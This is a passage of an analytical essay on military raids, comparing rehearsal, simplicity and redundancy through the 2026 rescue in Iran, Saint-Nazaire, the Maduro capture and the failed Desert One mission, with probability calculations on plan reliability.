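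Meanwhile the CIA spread word inside Iran that the Americans had already found the officer and were driving him out. Trump said that 155 aircraft took part, many of them to draw searchers towards false locations. American aircraft also bombed the roads around the officer's real location. Slayton's figure of almost 100 troops on the ground is close to the New York Times figure from April of about 100 special operations troops. The helicopters reached the officer and brought him back to the airstrip.

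It is still unclear how close the Iranians came. CBS reported in April that no intelligence suggested they knew where he was. According to Outlook India's *US Pilot Survived 50 Hours Behind Enemy Lines In Iran*, General Caine said in September that Iranian troops came within a few hundred metres. They could have come that close without knowing it, which would also fit the success of the deception.

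### The aircraft that could not leave

The two transport aircraft were supposed to fly everyone out at once, but neither could take off. *How a perilous US rescue mission in Iran nearly went off course* (Stewart, Ali and Pamuk, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who blamed a mechanical failure. The New York Times report, published at about the same time, says that the nose gear of at least one aircraft stuck in sandy ground. The next day, Trump blamed wet sand, and Slayton's report in September refers to deep sand. Sand is the more likely explanation, since several accounts mention it and the later official interviews did not contradict it.

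The commandos tried to free the wheels and failed. Three smaller aircraft then flew in to collect them, and the last of the force left at sunrise. *Trump, Officials Reveal Details of 'No-Fail' Rescue of Downed Pilots* (2026) calls this a contingency plan, but the official who spoke to Stewart and colleagues described a high-risk decision that left the commandos waiting for a couple of tense hours. Both descriptions are probably partly right. Three suitable aircraft could hardly have reached a remote strip in Iran that quickly unless they were already available, but a commander still had to decide whether to risk three more crews on ground that had just trapped two aircraft.

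The Americans destroyed both transports so that Iran could not examine them. They also destroyed the small helicopters, because the replacement aircraft could not carry them. Stewart and colleagues count four helicopters, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rescue of DUDE 44* reports that Trump mentioned three. All the rescuers got out alive.

Trump credited talent and the size of the response, and added "a little luck too". Luck does seem to have played a part. The bombed roads and the decoys gave the force some time, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would be enough for an unplanned wait of hours.

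### A practice rescue in Wyoming

Almost everything in the plan for the rescue in Iran was familiar except the location. Ma notes in *The U.S. military set up an improvised airfield deep inside Iran* (2026) that American forces have long built temporary refuelling and rearming sites in wartime, and that troops regularly practise building them. A Marine unit had done so in the California desert two days before the F-15E went down.

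*A 2023 special ops exercise in Wyoming was a preview* (White, 2026) describes Agile Chariot, an exercise held from 30 April to 2 May 2023 that matched the Iran rescue much more closely. Air Force combat controllers, who specialise in making runways where there are none, parachuted in, cleared debris from a stretch of highway and guided in an MC-130J. Within minutes, soldiers unloaded two small MH-6 helicopters from its hold, and airmen flew off on them to find a "missing pilot". They treated his pretend injuries and brought him back to the aircraft while attack jets circled above.

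| | Wyoming, 2 May 2023 | Iran, 4–5 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport aircraft | At least one MC-130J | Two MC-130Js |
| Small helicopters | Two | Three or four |
| Landing surface | Paved highway | Sandy ground |
| Light | Day | Night |
| Troops on the ground | 19 airmen, plus helicopter crews | Almost 100 |
| Enemy | None | Iranian forces searching the area |
| Team sent ahead to check the strip | Yes | Officials have not said |

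White calls the Wyoming exercise a "near-dress rehearsal", but it was general training, because nobody there was preparing for a particular mountain. At least one of the units also took part in the real rescue. White does not establish how many of the same people did, and many could have moved on in the three years between. The units kept a method, including the order in which to unload the aircraft, and they knew that helicopters could be flying soon after landing. According to Trump, the crews in Iran assembled their helicopters in under ten minutes, faster than the plan required.

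The exercise took place on a highway that the Air Force had already certified as a runway. A loaded transport doesn't sink into a highway, so the exercise gave them no practice with the ground that later trapped the aircraft. The chain-link fence in the Abbottabad replica similarly lacked the feature that caused trouble in that raid.

Combat controllers train to test soil for this purpose. If a team checked the Iranian strip before the landing, either it misjudged the ground or the weather changed afterwards. If no team went, the force skipped a step it had practised in Wyoming, perhaps because there was no time or because parachutists might have alerted the Iranians.

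### Ten thousand missions

McRaven has said that he had been exposed to about 10,000 missions before the bin Laden raid in 2011. If most of them took place in the ten years after September 11, 2001, that is between two and three a day, so he must have followed the great majority from a headquarters. Even so, he had seen most of the common ways a raid goes wrong.

No amount of rehearsal for one target could give him this. Suppose that a certain fault, such as two teams mistaking each other for the enemy, happens in one raid in 500. Someone who follows 10,000 raids should see it about 20 times. A force that rehearses its plan 30 times has about a 6 per cent chance of seeing it, if the fault is as likely in a rehearsal as in a raid. It may well be less likely, since there is no enemy fire in a rehearsal. Long experience therefore prepares people for rare accidents better than a few weeks on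 a replica, and it probably helps to explain how the commanders in Iran coped with losing both transports.

The figure is less reassuring about anything those missions did not involve, and McRaven still wanted rehearsals before promising the president anything.

### How far general practice can replace rehearsal

At Entebbe and in Iran, general practice took the place of most specific rehearsal, and the operations still succeeded. Soldiers who could already clear a room or assemble a helicopter in the dark only had to learn where and when to do it, which can take minutes. The clearest example is the soldier who replaced another on the flight to Entebbe. A force without those skills could not have learned them in the time available, even with a very good model of the terminal.

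This works less well when several teams must coordinate within seconds. The squads at Entebbe knew how to enter a building, but they had rarely practised entering this one together, and they got in one another's way when a delay could have killed the hostages. The Iran plan had more slack between steps. If the helicopters had taken 20 minutes to assemble instead of 15, the officer would have waited a little longer in his crevice. A planner with one night to rehearse would do well to spend it on the steps with the least slack, as the Israelis largely did.

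The Israelis could not have learned from either kind of practice which hall the hostages were in, nor could the Americans have learned how much weight the ground would bear. A planner short of time may therefore gain more from another look at the target than from another rehearsal, as long as looking doesn't give the plan away.

The two cases show that a well-trained force can succeed with little rehearsal for the target, but not how often it would. Judging the odds would also require looking at hurried rescues that failed, such as the attempt at Ma'alot by Sayeret Matkal, the same skilled unit that raided Entebbe.

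## Simplicity: why fewer steps help, and a large raid that worked anyway

A force with little time to rehearse can try to make each part of its plan more reliable, as the Israelis did in their one night of rehearsal on the model. It can also leave parts out, which McRaven's principle of simplicity favours. Yet in January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro with a plan that involved more than 150 aircraft.

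### Three ways to remove a step

Gagnon (2002), in *Network-Centric Special Operations*, divides McRaven's idea of simplicity into three elements: limited objectives, good intelligence and innovation.

Political leaders usually set a raid's overall aim, but the planners can decide how many separate tasks the force must complete to achieve it. At Abbottabad the SEALs had to find one man in one house. A second target would have needed its own team, route and timing, and someone to watch for problems with that team.

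Good intelligence lets planners drop the steps a force would otherwise need to locate its targets. Rudolf Witzig, who planned the attack on Eben Emael, had aerial photographs of the fort and blueprints from a German subcontractor who had helped build it. According to The Objective Standard, he knew from these exactly where the guns were. He marked out the distances between them on an airfield and showed each man his own objective, so nobody had to search the roof under fire.

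Innovation can mean new equipment or new tactics. The gliders and shaped charges at Eben Emael spared the Germans from climbing the walls and breaking into the gun positions. The gliders also added a step, because the pilots had to learn to take off at night and land within 15 to 30 yards of their targets, but this was worthwhile because they could practise the landing at home. The stealth helicopters used at Abbottabad were less clearly worthwhile, because they made the border crossing safer but hovering harder.

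Simplicity also affects the other principles. McRaven argues that a complicated plan is hard to conceal and even harder to rehearse, which makes surprise and speed nearly impossible. Gagnon notes that rehearsing the likely variations of an operation takes extra time, and a plan with more parts has more variations.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a plan has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others. The whole plan then succeeds with probability pⁿ.

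| Number of steps | Each step succeeds 90% of the time | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 40 | 1% | 13% | 67% |

A team that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time would have about a 36 per cent chance of completing a 20-step plan. Improving each step to 99 per cent would raise that chance to about 82 per cent. Cutting the plan to four steps would help about as much, even if the team stayed at 95 per cent per step.

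Removing steps and rehearsing them both raise pⁿ, the chance that every step succeeds. If each step has a small chance q of failing, pⁿ is roughly e^(−nq), where nq is the expected number of failures. Halving n therefore helps about as much as halving q. Ten steps that each succeed 95 per cent of the time give about a 60 per cent chance of overall success, and so do twenty steps at 97.5 per cent.

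Planners who cut steps can also rehearse the remaining ones more. Suppose a force has 60 hours to practise. That allows three hours for each step of a 20-step plan, or six hours for each step of a 10-step plan. If doubling the practice halves each step's failure rate from 5 to 2.5 per cent, the 10-step plan has about a 78 per cent chance of success, compared with about 36 per cent for the 20-step plan.

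Steps are rarely equally reliable, so it matters which one the planners remove. If 19 steps each succeed 99 per cent of the time and one succeeds only 60 per cent, the plan has about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding. Removing the weak step raises this to 83 per cent, while removing any of the others barely changes it.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

The steps of a raid are not independent, because many of them depend on whether the enemy is surprised. When steps tend to succeed together, multiplying their separate chances makes a long plan look worse than it is. In the most extreme case, 20 steps that each succeed 95 per cent of the time would all succeed or all fail together, and the plan would have a 95 per cent chance of success instead of the 36 per cent that multiplying gives. But multiplying is too optimistic when one step makes another more likely to fail, for example if a diversion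 wakes the guards.

Some steps are not essential either. A raid can miss a secondary target and still do what its government wanted.

Planners also add steps to make other steps safer. Suppose a helicopter has a 50 per cent chance of getting past an enemy's air defences. Five supporting actions, each 95 per cent reliable and all necessary, might raise that chance to 95 per cent. The plan now has six steps instead of one, but its chance of success rises from 50 to about 74 per cent.

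Nobody can count steps uniformly, since "fly to the target" could be one step or fifty. The formula is therefore much more useful for comparing two versions of the same plan than for deciding whether one raid was simpler than another.

### Eleven targets at Saint-Nazaire

McRaven's example of excessive complexity is the British raid on the German-held port of Saint-Nazaire on 28 March 1942. The port had the only dry dock on the French Atlantic coast large enough for the German battleship *Tirpitz*. The British planned to ram the dock's outer gate with an old destroyer, HMS *Campbeltown*, and leave the ship there with several tons of explosives on a delayed fuse.

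Besides the ramming, the plan called for commandos to land from the destroyer and from wooden motor launches, demolish machinery and lock gates around the port, hold the area, and leave in the launches. McRaven, quoted in The Objective Standard, counts 611 men and eleven major targets. The 257 commandos came from eight units, most of which had not met before the final weeks of training. As many as fifty elements might have to act independently and then reassemble on time.

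The Son Tay raiders had only a handful of helicopters, so they could practise for one going missing. If each group may or may not arrive, three groups make eight possible combinations, while fifty make more than a thousand trillion.

The British held one dress rehearsal, and McRaven notes that it revealed how difficult the plan was. It was probably Exercise Vivid, which the Admiralty's *The Attack on St. Nazaire* (1948) describes as a test of Plymouth's defences that also served as a cover story. The force returned from Vivid on 23 March and sailed for St. Nazaire on the 26th, so the planners had hardly any time to act on what they had learned.

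The raiders nearly lost surprise during the voyage. On the morning of the 27th, the escorting destroyers attacked a German submarine but failed to sink it, and that afternoon it reported destroyers and torpedo boats heading west. German commanders concluded that the British were either going home after laying mines or moving boats to Gibraltar. They sent five torpedo boats to search, and these were at sea when the raiders entered the river. The submarine's report therefore helped the raid by drawing away boats that the Admiralty considered stronger than the British force.

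The bombing that the planners added to distract the defenders did some harm. Defense Media Network reports that they wanted 350 bombers, but days before the raid the number fell to 62, with most of the targets away from the docks. Both British commanders feared that such an attack would alert the Germans instead. They were at least partly right, since the U.S. Naval Institute says that the bombing made some of the Germans ashore suspect trouble.

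*Campbeltown* rammed the gate. Her charge exploded later than expected but destroyed the gate, and the Germans could not use the dock for the rest of the war. According to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, demolition charges also severely damaged the inner gate and destroyed the machinery for opening both gates, and the pumping machinery was destroyed, but the power station survived.

Only 5 of the 18 vessels that entered the harbour returned to Britain, and the Germans killed, wounded or captured most of the raiders.

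### Would a simpler plan have saved lives?

McRaven blames the complexity of the plan for these losses. The historian Speller, in *‘Hell has many different names’*, puts more weight on the launches and on the decision to attack a strongly defended port head-on. The launches had no armour, and the Navy had fitted extra petrol tanks on their decks so they could make the return trip. Captain Micky Burn, one of only two men to get ashore from his launch, later called the boats "death traps".

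These explanations overlap, because the launches were in the harbour to land commandos at several places and then take them home. If the British had sent only *Campbeltown* and a few fast boats to collect her crew, far fewer men would have been exposed to German guns in boats carrying petrol. The remaining boats would have been just as vulnerable, so a simpler plan would probably have reduced the number of deaths more than the danger to each man.

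A simpler plan would also have done less useful damage. If the raid had destroyed only the outer gate, the Germans might have repaired the dock sooner. The charge in *Campbeltown* might have failed to explode, and the commandos' demolitions would then have been the main result of the raid. The dock machinery was therefore worth attacking. Attacking all eleven targets is harder to justify, since each extra one exposed more men for a smaller gain.

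The arithmetic helps to explain how such a complicated raid achieved its main aim. If each of the eleven targets had an independent 70 per cent chance of destruction, the chance of destroying them all would be only 2 per cent. But the British didn't need all eleven. According to the Admiralty, the planners were ready to sacrifice everything else to get *Campbeltown* in, and realised that getting out again "would be another matter". Getting the ship to the dock gate took fairly few steps, and most of the raid's complexity lay elsewhere, where it led to many deaths but did not stop the ship.

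Speller also describes the much larger raid on Dieppe in August 1942, which involved 253 ships and craft and failed disastrously. In one of its few successes, 252 men of No. 4 Commando attacked a single battery of six guns. Their commander, Lord Lovat, knew they would have to advance a mile inland, so he made them run a mile in full kit every morning before breakfast. They destroyed the battery and suffered 45 casualties.

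No. 3 Commando had an equally clear task on the other side of the town, but its boats ran into a German convoy on the way and were scattered. Most of the men who landed could not get far from the beach. Nineteen others landed elsewhere and kept the German guns largely quiet by sniping at the crews. Having only one objective probably made it easier for those nineteen to carry on without the rest of the unit.

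### A statistical test

Lillbacka (2016), in *Special Operations Principles and Finnish Long Range Patrols during WWII*, tested McRaven's principles on 84 Finnish patrols that had deliberately made contact with the enemy. His statistical model estimated each principle's direct effect on success and its indirect effects through the other principles. He found significant effects for security, purpose and surprise, but not for simplicity.

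This is weak evidence against simplicity. Lillbacka says the patrols rarely violated some of the principles, and that this may explain the missing effects. If nearly all the plans were simple, the data cannot show how much worse complicated ones would have done. Patrols on foot behind enemy lines also have little in common with a raid involving dozens of ships or aircraft.

He also suggests that simplicity is "contextual", meaning that how much a force needs depends on the case, and that McRaven's definition doesn't specify which circumstances matter. This criticism is more serious, and the capture of Maduro illustrates it well.

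### The capture of Maduro

Most of the public account of the raid comes from General Caine, who spoke at President Trump's Florida compound later the same day. Defense One reports his description in detail.

American intelligence teams had spent months learning where Maduro lived and travelled, what he ate and what pets he had. Meanwhile the force planned and rehearsed. Trump said it used a replica of the house. The troops were ready in early December but waited about a month for the right conditions, including the weather, the chance of surprise and the risk to civilians.

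Trump gave the order at 10:46 p.m. Eastern time on 2 January. More than 150 aircraft took off from about 20 bases and ships. The helicopters carrying the assault force flew 100 feet above the sea and then hid from radar behind high ground. Other forces attacked the air defences and, according to Trump, turned off most of the lights in Caracas. The helicopters reached Maduro's compound at 1:01 a.m. Eastern time and came under fire. Maduro and his wife surrendered, and the force was back over the water at 3:29.

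Almost two and a half hours passed between the landing and the return to the sea, far longer than McRaven's half hour. The troops spent part of that time flying, and Caine did not say how long they were in the house. He did say they fought several times on the way out, so the defenders had begun to respond.

Caine said that the force had rehearsed "to ensure that we cannot get it wrong", and he described the operation as a "well-oiled machine". He also acknowledged that one aircraft had been hit but could still fly. Later press reports added that this was the lead helicopter and that gunfire had wounded its pilot. These reports are compatible with Caine's account, but they suggest that rehearsal had not ruled out failure, because slightly more accurate fire might have brought the helicopter down with troops on board.

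Caine also said that the failure of one component "would have endangered the entire mission", but the force could probably have managed without many of its aircraft. A force that sends several fighters to protect one group of helicopters can usually spare one. If the raid had needed all 150 aircraft, and each had a 99 per cent chance of doing its job, it would have had only a 22 per cent chance of success. The aircraft may have been far more reliable than that, but this is a less plausible explanation.

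### Simple for whom?

The soldiers who entered the compound had a fairly simple task. They had to land at one house, find two people and take them away, which was familiar work for American special forces. Most of the complexity was in getting them there and back. Air strikes, electronic attacks and the blackout removed obstacles that the assault team would otherwise have had to deal with itself. The gliders had done much the same at Eben Emael, but here it took many more people.

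At Saint-Nazaire, the assault force itself had to carry out the complicated part of the plan. Small parties of commandos had to find their own targets in the dark, place their charges and then meet again at the launches. When boats sank or landed their men in the wrong place, the parties lost contact with one another. Burn spent hours wandering around the port, sometimes running into German patrols. In Caracas, a fighter pilot could have made mistakes without changing what the soldiers in the house had to do.

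Some of the support still had to be timed closely to the assault. Strikes on the air defences would have warned Maduro's guards if they came much too early, and left the helicopters exposed if they came too late. Complexity was most dangerous here, and much of the joint rehearsal was presumably meant to get this timing right.

Better communications also make a large force easier to coordinate than it was in 1942. Gagnon argues that people who share the same current picture of a battle can adjust to one another by following simple rules, without waiting for orders. He cites a US Air Force evaluation of more than 12,000 flights, in which F-15 fighters with a shared digital picture had kill ratios about 2.6 times as high as F-15s with only voice radio. Air combat is different from a raid, but Caine said intelligence teams kept the troops in Caracas informed as events unfolded, which nobody could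 have done for Burn.

The long wait for good conditions shows another disadvantage of a complicated plan. Suppose a raid needs four independent conditions, such as clear enough weather and a target who is at home, and each holds on half of all nights. All four would hold on only one night in sixteen. A force that had to go on a particular night would probably fail, but a force that could wait 30 nights would have about an 86 per cent chance of getting a suitable night. The Americans could wait, but the Israelis in 1976 had to act before the hijackers' deadline.

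The Maduro raid therefore refutes the principle if "simple" means few aircraft and people. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that the people at the target should have few tasks, and that few of those tasks should depend on exact timing by others. McRaven's defenders should be careful with this reply, because somebody can always find a simple core in a raid that worked. The claim is testable only if a planner lists the assault team's essential steps, and the support each one depends on, before the raid. Such a list would have made Saint-Nazaire look complicated and the work inside Maduro's house look fairly simple.

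### Intelligence and overwhelming force

Simplicity may not explain much of the success in Caracas. Caine said the mission would have been impossible without the intelligence agencies. He did not mention an informant in the remarks that Defense One reported, but Dawn, citing unnamed sources, reported that the CIA had an informant close to Maduro. If that is correct, the Americans had the kind of evidence they had lacked at Son Tay.

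McRaven would count this as simplicity, since good intelligence is one of his three elements of simplicity. That makes the two explanations hard to compare. If knowing where Maduro slept counts as simplicity, almost any well-informed raid is simple, however many aircraft it uses. It seems clearer to treat intelligence as a separate cause that allows a plan to be simpler.

Overwhelming force could also explain the raid's success, though it fits awkwardly with a theory about small forces. The assault team was probably small compared with the Venezuelan forces around the capital, but the United States could attack the air defences, darken the city and keep aircraft overhead for the whole raid. With that much support, a force can survive mistakes that would destroy a smaller one.

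The capture of Maduro probably owed more to force and intelligence together than to simplicity, though one raid that had all three is not enough to tell how much each contributed. Neither force nor intelligence would have been enough alone, because bombing his house could not have brought him out alive and knowing his address would not have got troops into a defended city. Simplicity had its clearest effect inside the compound, where the troops had one job to do while under fire.

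## Redundancy: spare capacity and the failure at Desert One

A plan with fewer steps has fewer things that can go wrong, but some still may. Redundancy means having spare people, equipment or routes so that the plan can continue if something fails. It is not one of McRaven's six principles, but several of the successful raids depended on it.

Operation Eagle Claw, the American attempt to free the hostages held in Tehran, had some redundancy but not enough. The mission needed six helicopters to continue beyond a refuelling site in the Iranian desert. Eight took off, but only five were fit to go on.

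### Ways to be redundant

The simplest way to build in redundancy is to send more units than the plan needs. This works only if a spare unit can do the missing unit's job, which is why the Son Tay raiders learned one another's tasks.

An alternative route protects against problems that a second team on the same route can't solve, such as a blocked door.

A reserve force waits somewhere safer until the commander calls for it, as the backup helicopter did near Abbottabad. An event that stops the main force is less likely to stop the reserve too, but the reserve takes time to arrive.

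Planners can also choose points where the force can turn back with little loss, which gives them something like a spare attempt. Suppose a raid has a 60 per cent chance of working on any night, and the force can always recognise a bad night early enough to go home unnoticed. With two independent nights, the raid's chance of success rises to 84 per cent.

### The plan for Tehran

Iranian militants seized the American embassy on 4 November 1979. The best account of the military's attempt to free the hostages is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), written by six senior officers under Admiral James Holloway. None had worked on the mission, but one, Leroy Manor, had commanded the Son Tay raid.

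The plan took two nights because Tehran was so far from any base the Americans could use. On the first night, RH-53D helicopters would fly nearly 600 nautical miles from the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* to Desert One, a landing site beside a road. C-130 transport aircraft would bring fuel and the soldiers by another route. The helicopters would then carry the soldiers to a hideout before daylight.

In January the planners decided they needed at least seven helicopters at take-off, six at Desert One and five at the hideout. They put an eighth on the carrier, and all eight flew on the night of the mission. According to Time's *Debacle in The Desert*, the Pentagon thought four would be enough to take the hostages out of the embassy. These minimums allowed for losing about one helicopter at each stage.

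The planners had started with four helicopters and added more because the assault force kept growing and helicopters lift less in warm air. The Holloway group thought eight gave enough redundancy for the original force, but the planners used up some of that spare capacity by adding soldiers and equipment.

### How eight became five

About two hours after take-off on 24 April 1980, a cockpit warning indicated that a rotor blade on Helicopter 6 might be failing. The blades contained pressurised nitrogen, and a loss of pressure could mean a crack. The crew landed, confirmed the warning and abandoned the aircraft, as normal procedure required. Another helicopter picked them up.

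A leaking valve or seal could have caused the same warning. The Holloway group found that no RH-53D blade had cracked in more than 38,000 flying hours. The manufacturer had calculated that a cracked blade on this family of helicopters would last about 27 hours at 120 knots, roughly the speed of this flight. Desert One was about three hours away. A warning of this kind had caused an abort in training, but the pilots did not have this information on the night.

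An hour later, the remaining seven helicopters flew through a cloud of suspended dust and then into a larger, thicker one. The pilots were navigating by sight, with night-vision goggles, and the formation broke up.

In the second cloud, Helicopter 5 lost several flight and navigation instruments, and its pilot turned back to the *Nimitz*. He was about 25 minutes from clear air and 55 minutes from Desert One. He later said he would probably have continued if he had known the weather ahead was clear.

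Helicopter 2 reached Desert One with a hydraulic fault. Fluid had leaked through a cracked nut, and a pump had failed. The crew had hoped to repair it there, but they had no spare pump, and the work would have taken too long even with one.

### The arithmetic of six out of eight

Suppose each helicopter has a probability p of being fit to continue from Desert One, regardless of what happens to the others. The chance that at least six of the eight are fit is

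28p⁶(1 − p)² + 8p⁷(1 − p) + p⁸.

The three terms are the chances of having exactly six, seven and eight working helicopters. The 28 is the number of ways to choose which two of the eight are not working.

If each of the eight helicopters is 90 per cent reliable, the chance that at least six will work is about 96 per cent. At 75 per cent reliability, the chance falls to about 68 per cent.

| Helicopters that take off | Chance of at least six if each is 90% reliable | If each is 75% reliable |
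|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 18% |
| 7 | 85% | 44% |
| 8 | 96% | 68% |
| 9 | 99% | 83% |
| 10 | More than 99% | 92% |

A planner who worked only with averages could miss this danger. If eight helicopters are each 75 per cent reliable, six will work on average, which is enough for the mission, but almost a third of the time fewer than six will work.

Reducing the number of helicopters needed also helps. At 75 per cent reliability, the chance of having at least five out of eight is 89 per cent, so needing only five would improve the odds more than adding a ninth helicopter. If four were enough, the chance would be 97 per cent. The growth of the assault force therefore made a shortage of helicopters more likely, even though the planners added helicopters to carry it.

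The planners had based their choice of eight helicopters on the judgement of experienced pilots and 18 months of data from the whole RH-53D fleet. The Holloway group concluded that planners free of other constraints would probably have asked for at least ten, and as many as twelve if they had used peacetime data. An annex to the original classified report, which the National Security Archive has published in part, says that the planners and the Joint Chiefs had been led to believe mechanical failure was less likely than it was.

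### Why the dust breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the helicopters fail independently. That is reasonable for the blade warning and the hydraulic leak, but the dust was a common-cause failure, a single event that affects several supposedly independent parts at once. All seven remaining helicopters flew into it, and it led Helicopter 5's pilot to turn back over an instrument fault that would have been tolerable in clear air.

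If there is a 10 per cent chance of dust too thick for any helicopter to cross, and each helicopter is otherwise 90 per cent reliable, sending eight gives about an 87 per cent chance of at least six getting through. Sending ten raises this to about 90 per cent, but adding more cannot raise it above 90 per cent because the dust would stop them all.

Six helicopters got through the dust to Desert One, but they arrived between 50 and 85 minutes late. The helicopters needed eight hours of darkness for their part of the first night, and the planners had allowed one extra hour. The slowest helicopter had used more than that hour before it landed to refuel. Two more helicopters on the same route would probably have been late as well. The Holloway group thought that even six working helicopters might have got into worse trouble by leaving Desert One so late.

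The best backup against a shared danger is one that the danger affects differently. A C-130, which had better navigation equipment, could have guided the helicopters through the dust, as similar aircraft had guided the Son Tay force through the mountains. The helicopters had no navigators, and the group thought a C-130 guide would most likely have brought Helicopter 5 to Desert One. The planners had rejected the idea because they expected clear weather and thought that matching the aircraft's different speeds would complicate the flight. *Memorandum From William Odom of the National Security Council Staff*, a private note to the president's national security adviser, called the omission "wholly inexcusable".

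Planners could also have prepared the crews to fly on instruments. The Christian Science Monitor quoted Holloway as saying they should have considered this. Extra practice alone would not have been enough, because the helicopters lacked the terrain-following radar and infrared equipment that would have helped the crews fly low in poor visibility.

The planners could also have sent an aircraft ahead to check the weather. It would have found the dust early enough for the commander to call off the flight and try another night. The planners decided against this because an extra flight along the route might alert people on the ground.

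Before the mission, the weather team had learned about the desert dust from a 1970 survey, and a table in the plan's weather annex showed where and in which months it occurred. But the forecasters had no direct contact with the pilots. An intelligence officer carried weather information between them, and the pilots later said that nobody had told them about the dust.

### The decision to stop

The first C-130 landed at Desert One before the helicopters. The men it carried stopped a bus and detained the 44 Iranians on board. They fired on a fuel truck and set it alight, and its driver escaped in another vehicle. The planners had expected traffic and prepared for it, but the operation was becoming much harder to hide.

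When Helicopter 2 proved unfit, the commander at the site radioed the task force commander that only five helicopters could continue. The task force commander told Washington that he intended to abort the operation, and President Carter agreed. Weeks earlier, the planners had set a minimum of six helicopters, so no one had to choose one during the mission.

Charles Pitman, the Marine colonel who had supervised the helicopters' preparation, later questioned the rule. According to an article on the defence website IDGA, he said the mission needed only five helicopters. The same article cites the journalist Mark Bowden's report that Charles Beckwith, who commanded the soldiers, refused to continue with five because he would have had to leave about twenty essential men behind.

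Whether the rule of six was sensible depends partly on how many helicopters the later stages needed. Suppose each had a 90 per cent chance of completing the next leg. If five had to reach the hideout, setting out with six would have given an 89 per cent chance of enough arriving, and setting out with five only 59 per cent. If four were enough, setting out with five would have given a 92 per cent chance. The rule was therefore sensible if the soldiers needed five helicopters at the hideout, but too strict if they could manage with four. Beckwith's objection is a good reason to think they could not, although Pitman knew the helicopters well.

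### The collision

The force still had to get out of Iran. One helicopter hit a C-130 loaded with soldiers while moving so that another helicopter could take on more fuel for the flight back to the *Nimitz*. Both aircraft caught fire. Eight crew members died and five other men were injured. The soldiers escaped from the burning transport. Exploding ammunition damaged several other helicopters. The commander put everyone on the remaining C-130s and left the helicopters behind.

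The commander had already cancelled the mission when the collision happened, so the collision did not cause the mission to fail. But withdrawing was also difficult, and the crews were doing it in darkness, noise and dust, with different movements from the ones they had come to perform.

The force had tested the refuelling on 13–14 April with two C-130s and four helicopters. On the night of the mission, four C-130s and six helicopters had their engines running, and the site was much more crowded than the one used for practice.

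### What the Holloway group blamed

The force had trained for more than five months, but it never rehearsed the whole joint plan. Units practised at widely separated sites, though parts of the force came together for exercises in the American desert. After some exercises, the C-130 crews flew back to their own base and sent in their criticisms, so they could not discuss problems face to face with the helicopter crews.

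The planners had reasons for not bringing everyone together to train. For most of the period they had to be ready to launch at short notice, so they ran a series of short, overlapping training programmes. The plan kept changing, and the commander did not judge Desert One suitable until 7 April, after the last major exercise. Bringing everyone together would also have made the preparations easier to notice.

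The group thought a full dress rehearsal would probably have exposed the problems of command at Desert One and the difficulty of moving aircraft around the crowded site. There was no identifiable command post, and some helicopter pilots did not recognise the people giving them orders. When somebody told them to leave their helicopters, they had to ask who he was.

The group named two direct causes of the decision to abort, the unexpectedly high rate of helicopter failures and the poor visibility. It did not blame the missing rehearsal, and it judged that better command at Desert One would not have changed the outcome. A rehearsal might have prevented the collision, though probably only if the crews had practised the withdrawal as well as the arrival.

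Partial rehearsals had already given some warning of both direct causes. An exercise in mid-January had revealed problems with weather and helicopter reliability. More practice would have helped little unless the planners acted on what they learned from it. Even a perfect rehearsal in the American desert might not have included dust like Iran's.

The group was more critical of how the planners had handled secrecy. This criticism was one of its two general conclusions, although the group admitted that the issue was its most controversial and that the force had stayed secret until after the withdrawal. Secrecy had discouraged a full rehearsal, a weather flight, direct contact between forecasters and pilots, and a larger helicopter force. It had also kept outsiders from reviewing the plan, so the planners mostly checked their own work.

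The policy also mattered during the flight. The lead C-130's crew knew about the dust and the clear weather at Desert One, but strict limits on radio use kept them from telling the crew of Helicopter 5. The group thought secure messages could have reached the helicopters with little risk of discovery. A short message might have saved the mission without adding another helicopter.

The other general conclusion was that the Joint Chiefs had improvised the organisation from the start. Command was clear at the top but confused lower down, where several officers had overlapping responsibility for the air training. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Desert One* reports that Major General James Vaught, who commanded the task force, had no experience of special operations or missions involving several services. Secrecy also prevented him from using an existing organisation.

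Holloway's group found no neglect or incompetence, and thought the plan had a good chance of success. It said no single change would have guaranteed a rescue. Odom thought the group had softened its judgements, and that its evidence justified forced resignations at a very high level. He accepted some of the blame because he had encouraged confidence in the operation without seeing enough of the rehearsals. His criticism of the organisation is persuasive, but the two aircraft faults show that better commanders could still have lost helicopters.

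### The price of more helicopters

If ten helicopters had flown and the same three had dropped out, seven would have been fit to continue. The *Nimitz* had room for a few more helicopters than it carried, and the group thought there was enough fuel at Desert One for at least ten if the planners had accepted a smaller reserve.

But every extra helicopter would have made the force easier to detect and needed fuel, a crew and somewhere to park. In an explanation published by The American Presidency Project, President Carter said that eight helicopters gave sufficient redundancy without putting too much strain on refuelling and withdrawal. Time reported that Shimon Peres, Israel's defence minister during the Entebbe raid, strongly supported the argument that a larger force would have been riskier.

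The best number of helicopters depends heavily on how reliable they are. Suppose each one adds an independent 5 per cent chance that somebody spots the force and ruins the mission. The chance of staying hidden with n helicopters is then 0.95ⁿ. Multiplying this by the chance that at least six remain fit to fly gives a rough estimate of the chance of success.

This example assumes that the mission needs six working helicopters and that each one sent has an independent 5 per cent chance of ruining it, a figure invented for illustration. If each helicopter is 90 per cent reliable, eight is the best number to send, with about a 64 per cent chance of success, compared with 60 per cent for ten. If each is only 75 per cent reliable, ten is best, with a 55 per cent chance compared with 45 per cent for eight. Planners could therefore reasonably choose eight if they thought the helicopters were more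 reliable than they were.

Redundancy also conflicts with simplicity. Planners have to coordinate the spares, and units in a larger force have more chances to obstruct one another. The collision at Desert One happened while crews were moving helicopters around the tankers, so two more helicopters could have made that step more dangerous.

Spares interfere less if they can wait elsewhere. In the 2026 rescue in Iran, three smaller aircraft flew in only after the two transports got stuck. A reserve is harder to arrange when the spare aircraft have to fly hundreds of miles and refuel before they can be useful, as at Desert One. The reserve also has to be close enough to arrive while the mission can still succeed.

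### Turning back while it is cheap

The abort at Desert One stopped the soldiers from continuing towards Tehran with too few helicopters, but it came too late to keep the attempt secret. By then the Americans had detained a busload of people, burned a truck and abandoned a helicopter in the desert. Even without the collision, a second attempt by the same route would have been much harder.

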